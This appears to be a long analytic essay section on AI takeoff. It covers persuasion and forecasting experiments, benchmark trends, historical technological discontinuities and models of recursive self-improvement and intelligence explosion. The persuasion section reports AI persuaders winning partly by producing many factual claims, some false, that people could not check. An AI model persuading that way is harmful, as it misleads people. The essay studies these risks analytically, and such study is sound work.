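p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 80% gets 0.22, so perfect judgement would improve their score by less than 5%. But the chance depends on what the forecaster can find out, so error that looks unavoidable to one forecaster may be avoidable for another. A coin in the air has a 50% chance of landing heads for someone watching, and perhaps a much higher or lower chance for someone with a high-speed camera.

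### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how many points their ratings moved, compared with those of people who chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

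| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

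In Bostrom's terms, the AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come more from speed than from quality. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. People could rarely tell which claims were false, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

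In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A short-lived effect can still matter on the day of a vote, and repeated conversations might keep it going, but nobody has tested that yet.

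*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The persuasion experiment doesn't falsify their prediction, which was only that AI would not excel at getting people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed tests with charity donations because people often give to charity voluntarily. The experiment tested whether people would donate part of a £1 bonus, which is very different from handing over a password. It also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use the tools that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

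The result is much stronger evidence against their reasoning. They said that human slowness was irrelevant in most fields and that people were essentially at the limit in persuasion. In text conversations, slowness mattered a great deal, and even coached experts fell well short of what was possible. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people might do better face to face, or when persuading friends who already trust them.

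### Forecasting

The evidence on forecasting has changed quickly. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best AI model on one set of questions had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, the site's own AI forecaster came 37th out of 551.

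On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were about level with superforecasters on its own questions.

The win is weaker evidence than it sounds. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Many of the human entrants are amateurs. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared 173 AI forecasters with professional forecasters on 297 questions in early 2026, and the professionals were still narrowly ahead.

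AI forecasters can at least do a great deal of research. Telling the Future describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, it can do work that would take the author a week.

It is less clear how well AI systems can judge the effects of a decision. Predicting how a new law would change a company's profits, for example, is harder than predicting whether the law will pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought it was still behind the best people. Planning depends on answering these questions, so an AI that wins forecasting contests could still be an ordinary strategist.

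So far, these results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If people are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. But AI would also catch up with people first if it were on its way to becoming much better than them. A 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times gives some reason to expect more improvement. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Much of what ordinary forecasters might have attributed to chance was therefore predictable, and some of what superforecasters attributed to chance may be too.

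### Fast feedback and slow feedback

Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to fast feedback that a computer can check. They expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on real experiments, which are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult math problems with checkable answers. The best AI score at the time was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. In between, Epoch had corrected many of the problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but corrections can't explain a difference that large.

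New theorems take more checking than test answers do. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so they are best treated as claims until mathematicians have examined them. Even when a proof passes the computer's check, a person needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript.

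There is less evidence from laboratory biology, and it is older. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference of about one person. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm from AI.

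The trial also measured how much AI helped beginners, who still had to do the lab work themselves. An expert might have known better which advice to follow, and a superintelligence might direct skilled technicians or robots. Newer models could also give better instructions than those of mid-2025. The trial is therefore weak evidence of the most that AI could achieve in biology, though it suggests that good written advice doesn't quickly turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker.

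Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people more time to prepare. Even an AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, suppliers of specialised materials and regulators. These delays would be much shorter for work it could do entirely on a computer, such as breaking into a network or improving its own software.

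## Discontinuity and the speed of takeoff

Premise 4 is that the passage from human-level intelligence to far beyond it may be short or abrupt. How much time people would have to respond to a superintelligence depends partly on whether this is true. Arguments about it often conflate a sudden jump in progress, growth that is smooth but very fast, and a large effect on the world.

### Jumps, fast growth and large effects

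A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of progress far above what its earlier trend predicted. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it.

Telecommunications changed the world much more, mostly without such jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) multiplied the amount of data a link could carry by the distance it covered, and found no jump of more than ten years in this measure between 1840 and 2015.

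Progress can also be very fast without any jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

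### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. In Kokotajlo's summary, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Davidson's forecast would be moderate in these terms, though many people in the debate would call it slow.

Writers who describe a takeoff as slow are usually following Paul Christiano, who proposed a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. If output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, the takeoff would count as slow even though all three doublings took only seven years.

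Kokotajlo applied a general version of the test to estimates of past world output, looking for any doubling that came without an earlier one at least a quarter as fast. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, because growth had already been speeding up. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, so the two exceptions may be due more to errors in the data than to real jumps in growth.

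Economic growth can also be a poor guide to progress in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years while it was too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. Suppose AI starts at one ten-thousandth of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%:

| Year | Growth of the AI part | Growth of the whole economy |
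|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 900% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 900% | 11% |
| 4 | 900% | 78% |
| 5 | 900% | 425% |

In this example, a one-year doubling of output begins early in the fourth year, before any four-year doubling is complete. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout. A real AI industry would probably run short of chips and electricity before it grew this much, but someone watching only total output would get very little warning.

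### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

size of jump = (new value − old value) / earlier yearly rate − years between them

Its clearest example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance if they are cold enough. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. The record in 1986 was about 35 kelvin, or 35 degrees above absolute zero, but in 1987 physicists found that a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen worked at about 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 degrees would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the discovery came about 140 years ahead of the trend.

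The record then rose by about 5.7 degrees a year, fast enough to cover 58 degrees in about a decade. The discovery was both a jump and the start of a faster trend. It let people cool superconductors with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than liquid helium, but most power lines still use ordinary metal.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least a century. Many of the earlier trends were too short or noisy to extrapolate with confidence, but ten events produced a jump of at least a century that was clearly outside the earlier trend. They included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

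Twelve of the 38 trends, or about a third, contained one of these large, clear jumps. But the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to have them, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a third of those would survive closer study, which would leave 4 of 50, or 8%, and thinks even that may be too high.

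The result also depends on how one extends the old trend and what one measures. Warships had been growing in size at an increasing rate before the Great Eastern. If the trend follows an accelerating curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts doubts, on weak evidence, that they were clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

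### Whether the base rate applies to AI

The trends averaged about one large, clear jump per thousand years. If AI followed the same pattern, any one measure of AI progress would have about a 2% chance of such a jump in 20 years. With 50 independent measures, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one jump, so a jump on a single benchmark would not be very surprising. The modern rate may be higher than this average, since nine of the ten jumps happened after 1850, though records are also better for that period.

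AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that general intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, so progress would jump when somebody found it. The paper replies that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. Another is that developers could run huge numbers of copies as soon as they had one AGI. But all software can be copied this way. A new music player can spread to millions of computers in a day, and it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore multiply the effect of a jump, but it doesn't explain why a jump would happen.

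I find no stronger general reason for an abrupt change than the one in the history of transatlantic flight.

The planes of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best liners a few years later, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes gradually became faster and flew further over the next 16 years, but the transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919, when a plane could first cross the ocean and was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

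AI could cross a similar threshold in a job where partial automation is worth little. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough to drive alone. But a car can warn a human driver about bicycles long before then. When people and machines can share the work like this, most of the benefit arrives gradually.

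### The width of the human range

Yudkowsky has argued that the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and either of them. All human brains have nearly the same design, so getting an AI from a dull person's level to a genius's might take little engineering. In that case, AI would seem to make little progress for a long time and then pass through the whole human range very quickly.

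Chess is a well-documented counterexample. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that a program played at about beginner level (800 Elo) in 1957, and that the best program passed the best human rating 49 years later, in 2006, with a rating of 2902. AI Impacts (2020) also collected times for Go, the video game StarCraft and image recognition, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds draughts.

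| Task | Range that AI crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional level | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The early ratings are uncertain, but the rate of progress doesn't seem to have changed much around the human level. Most of these tasks are games, though, and for much of the period only small teams with slow computers worked on them. Progress might have been much faster with the money and hardware that AI companies have now.

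Differences between people also suggest that human ability varies widely. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

We can't infer how hard it would be to build a better mind from the similarity of human brains or the variety of human performance. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if intelligence were very hard to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to design. The idea of a range of intelligence also assumes a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that people place narrow AI below humans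 on such a scale even when it does some tasks better than any human.

### How quickly AI now passes new tests

Recent benchmarks have lasted months instead of decades. AI came close to full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath within 14 months of its launch. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5% when it was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

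On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of what it had seen. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

These times aren't directly comparable with the 49 years for chess. Researchers design new benchmarks to be just beyond what current models can do, so the count starts when AI is already close to succeeding. If we counted from 1990, the time AI took to win at chess would also be much shorter.

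Percentages can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem rise tenfold every few months, from 1:100 to 1:10, 1:1, 10:1 and 100:1. Its score goes from about 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Most of the gain comes in the two middle steps, even though the odds improve by the same factor each time.

The apparent acceleration in ARC-AGI-3 scores may come entirely from measuring progress in percentage points. The best score rose by about 7 points a month between March and July, then by about 24 a month until September. If we treat the scores as success rates, though, the odds of success roughly tripled every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't exactly success rates.

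### Broader trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It later found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is close to the pace from GPT-5 to Astra. On this index, progress sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

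In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview briefly seemed to break the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the model made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On Epoch's index itself, outside estimates put the model on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating.

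Even if the Anthropic figure is right, Mythos arrived only about four months early, and AI Impacts doesn't count jumps of less than ten years. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The historical base rate is therefore reassuring only about jumps of ten years or more. A jump of two or three years would be too small to appear in the study, but it could put one company far ahead of rivals who are normally months behind.

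METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every six and a half months since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months.

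METR could say only that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because it considers higher measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Todd used other scores to extrapolate a horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than any task in the set. The measure therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then. Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR needs skilled people to do them first.

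Some people expect the horizon to grow faster and faster, since a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on Todd's post disagreed, arguing that a junior programmer who can build a feature in a few weeks without much help can't necessarily lead a project that takes years.

### How the scale changes the trend

Even a perfectly measured trend can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord's example is chess. Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Chess programs gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, in roughly a straight line, so their odds of beating any fixed opponent rose exponentially, by a factor of about 180,000.

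El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI research has diminishing returns. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%. A model that goes from 80% to 90% halves its errors, and so does one that goes from 90% to 95%, although the second gain is half as many points. He also presents a smooth curve as evidence that progress has not suddenly accelerated, but he calculated it from the growth of computing power and an assumed scaling law, so it would have been smooth however the models performed.

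A measure can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a model makes mistakes at a constant rate, and any mistake ruins the task. Its 50% time horizon is then

0.69 / (chance of a mistake per hour)

If the chance of failure falls steadily from 4% to 3%, 2% and 1%, the horizon rises from 17 hours to 23, 35 and 69. When the chance reaches zero, the horizon is infinite, though the last improvement was no larger than the others. Real models don't fail in such a simple way, but Ord makes the same point about METR's measure. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer task METR uses. It might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems.

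If a quantity grows without limit as some date approaches, its logarithm does too, so switching from odds to Elo would not hide that. But the switch can turn exponential growth into a straight line. Someone who claims that AI progress is accelerating therefore has to say on which scale, and why that scale matters. For premise 4, the useful scales are those that come closest to measuring power, such as how much research a system can do or how many networks it can break into. These abilities are harder to measure than test scores.

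### Whether an explosion would matter more than steady progress

Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people pay too much attention to whether AI will improve itself explosively. In about three years, AI went from adding unreliably to solving mathematical problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at this rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years.

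He also thinks smooth progress in AI could have sudden effects. Businesses tend to adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity in that line of work then rises quickly for a short time, as it did with electricity. Industries could reach that point at different times, so an economy might have a series of local upheavals while the capability index rose in a straight line.

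Smith doubts that slowing AI down would do much about an intelligence explosion. If one would otherwise start in 2032, halving the pace of progress would delay it until about 2037. He considers a complete halt unrealistic and expects research on controlling AI to fall behind immediately if an explosion begins. But five extra years could help a government a great deal if it used them to write laws or secure its networks, so he seems too dismissive of a slowdown.

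Bostrom has a stronger case about where steady progress leads. A superintelligence that arrived after ten years of smooth improvement could be just as capable as one that arrived in a week. The speed of takeoff matters more for who controls it and how much warning everyone else gets.

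## Recursive self-improvement and the conditions for an explosion

The most common argument for a fast takeoff is that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term to any case in which AI helps build its successor, even if people still do almost all the work. The AI doesn't have to rewrite its own code.

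Good's argument that each machine could design a better one suggests that improvement could continue, but not that the total gain would be large. If the second machine is 50% better than the first, and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the machines improve forever but none is ever twice as good as the first. Each gain could also take longer than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) deals with this by using a stricter definition than Ord's, under which each system must help to produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

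### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In chapter 4 of his book, Bostrom expresses the speed of the loop as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. It can come from the developers or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each unit of improvement takes. It is low while easy improvements remain and high when only difficult ones are left.

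If a system does all the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, I. With a constant recalcitrance of k, the formula becomes

dI/dt = I / k

where dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence rises. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, a system that is twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Then

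dI/dt = I² / k

and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so intelligence becomes infinite after two years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach one, but the equation could still describe its growth well for a while.

Bostrom had a reason for considering the second case. As *Summary*, an online digest of a philosopher's critique, explains, he inferred from past progress in hardware and software that the capability of AI had been doubling every 18 months. If the effort behind that progress was constant, each unit of effort must have brought larger and larger gains, which means recalcitrance was falling as 1/I. He then added the machine's own effort to the developers', starting from a point where the two were equal. With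 both set to 1 at the start, this gives

dI/dt = (1 + I) × I / k

The critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that, under this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

Recent writers mostly use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

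Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is usually the efficiency of the software, or how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero means that each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

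Full automation changes this because better software then supplies more researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, the amount of labour is L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The new exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if p is above 1. Many papers instead use the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both p and r are above 1 when λ is greater than β, and below 1 when λ is smaller. Ord uses r for the exponent, so his figures aren't comparable with those in the other papers.

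Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Change in time per doubling | 13% less | None | 15% more |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
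| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first column, every doubling after that is faster still, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. In the last column, progress keeps slowing down.

Even a loop that slows down can make a large difference. If β is 0.8, the same ten doublings take 20 years with the loop, but more than 340 years if the number of researchers never changes. So r below 1 rules out a runaway acceleration, but AI could still greatly speed up its own development.

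### The time it takes to go around the loop

These equations treat progress as continuous, as if every small improvement went straight back into research. But a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of one cycle of improvement the generation time, and argues that earlier models did not capture how much depends on it.

He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff from 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

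2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, computers are only 32 times as fast at the end of year four as at the start. From then on, their speed multiplies by 16 every year. By the end of year ten they are more than 500 million times as fast as at the start, which is extraordinary growth but not a singularity.

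Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the system's ability grows without limit and infinitely many trips around the loop fit into a finite time. If successive trips take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much the system gains on each trip. If the trips get short fast enough, even small and shrinking gains can produce one. The standard equation doesn't show this because it doesn't include generation time.

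Ord estimates that the generation time is decades for a new method of printing chips and months for a better way to train a model, while an improvement to the software around a model can take seconds. But a system that only rewrites the software around itself probably soon runs out of useful changes. Ord thinks every important improvement loop has some minimum generation time.

He therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to have several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and the growth rate rises. Once generation times can shrink no further, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, the system approaches a limit on its ability and growth levels off.

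This also makes an explosion hard to recognise early. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the standard equation would suggest it was heading for a singularity. Ord shows that growth can continue in this pattern forever without reaching one. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that whether growth reaches a singularity may not matter much for safety, since research that simply ran ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

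*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the one for an infectious disease. It compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder the next improvements become. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The length of the cycle limits how fast this growth can happen. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25 times in a year, however productive the researchers are. With a three-month cycle, it could grow about fivefold.

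Burtsev also finds that companies can pass the threshold together even when none would pass it alone. Consider two companies that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Their combined number is 1.1. Keeping discoveries secret might then slow everyone down, including the company that keeps them secret.

### Estimates of the returns to research

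Whether progress would accelerate depends on r, which researchers have to infer from the past. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, compared improvements in three kinds of AI software with the number of research papers published in each field. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. Two reports from the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, had also put r at around 1 or higher. Tadepalli compares these estimates with a new one, based mainly on the cost of running AI models.

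| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought, *How Quick and Big* | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation* | Several | None | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, was 0.38 to 2.71. An earlier study of computer chess had a central estimate of 0.83. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1.

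Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses an idea that came largely from computer vision. A count of papers about language leaves out the work behind that idea. They suspect that the number of academic researchers grew more slowly than the number at AI companies. If so, including academics would raise the estimates of r.

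In an article published on 28 September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors worked out what these estimates would mean after full automation. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

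Chan and colleagues make this conditional on r staying the same and no other bottleneck appearing. The same equation gives infinite efficiency only two months later, so it must stop applying at some point. A λ above 1 is also odd, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ can't be above 1. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold acceleration would take more than two and a half years. An estimate of r therefore shows whether progress would speed up, but not how soon.

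However, the 17-month figure starts from today's pace and leaves out the size of the first automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, each day. Models in one set of AI research tasks used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. If an AI as good as an expert needed the same amount, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, but even two million is far more than the thousands of researchers at the leading companies.

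### Whether computing power would run out

Millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. They would test ideas by training models, which uses the same kind of chips that they run on. The estimates of r above come from years in which companies bought many more chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed the extra computing power.

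Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. In a second calculation, they used data from OpenAI since late 2022. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. From the way AI companies divide their spending, they guessed that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input:

research input = (computing power)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3)

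Research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just below 1.

If AI supplied more labour but computing power stayed the same, the bottleneck would be much worse. By this formula, eight times as much labour only doubles research input. Ho and Whitfill say that all their estimates of r should then be divided by three, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Progress would then slow down instead of exploding. The predicted tenfold acceleration in 17 months therefore depends on this bottleneck being much weaker than the formula implies.

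Other formulas limit the acceleration without preventing it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers one in which labour is a somewhat worse substitute for computing power. With equal weights on the two, it is

research input = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing power and L is labour, both set to 1 today. If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, even infinitely many brilliant AI researchers can only raise research input to 2⁵, or 32. Forethought gives the maximum as about 30. A year of progress would then take about 12 days, which hardly seems slow, but the acceleration couldn't continue beyond that. Economists estimate numbers like ρ from other industries, and nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

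Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for a compute bottleneck in 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted two models to the same data, and according to Tadepalli, the results range from labour being unable to replace computing power at all to the two being good substitutes.

A software-only explosion depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose an improvement in software lets every experiment run on a tenth of the computing power. If small experiments are enough, a company can run ten times as many. But the improvement also lets it train a model as good as one that used to need ten times the computing power. If researchers can only learn about that model from experiments ten times as large, they can't run any more of them than before. Chan and colleagues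 say that if experiments have to grow like this, the limited data are evidence against a software-only explosion.

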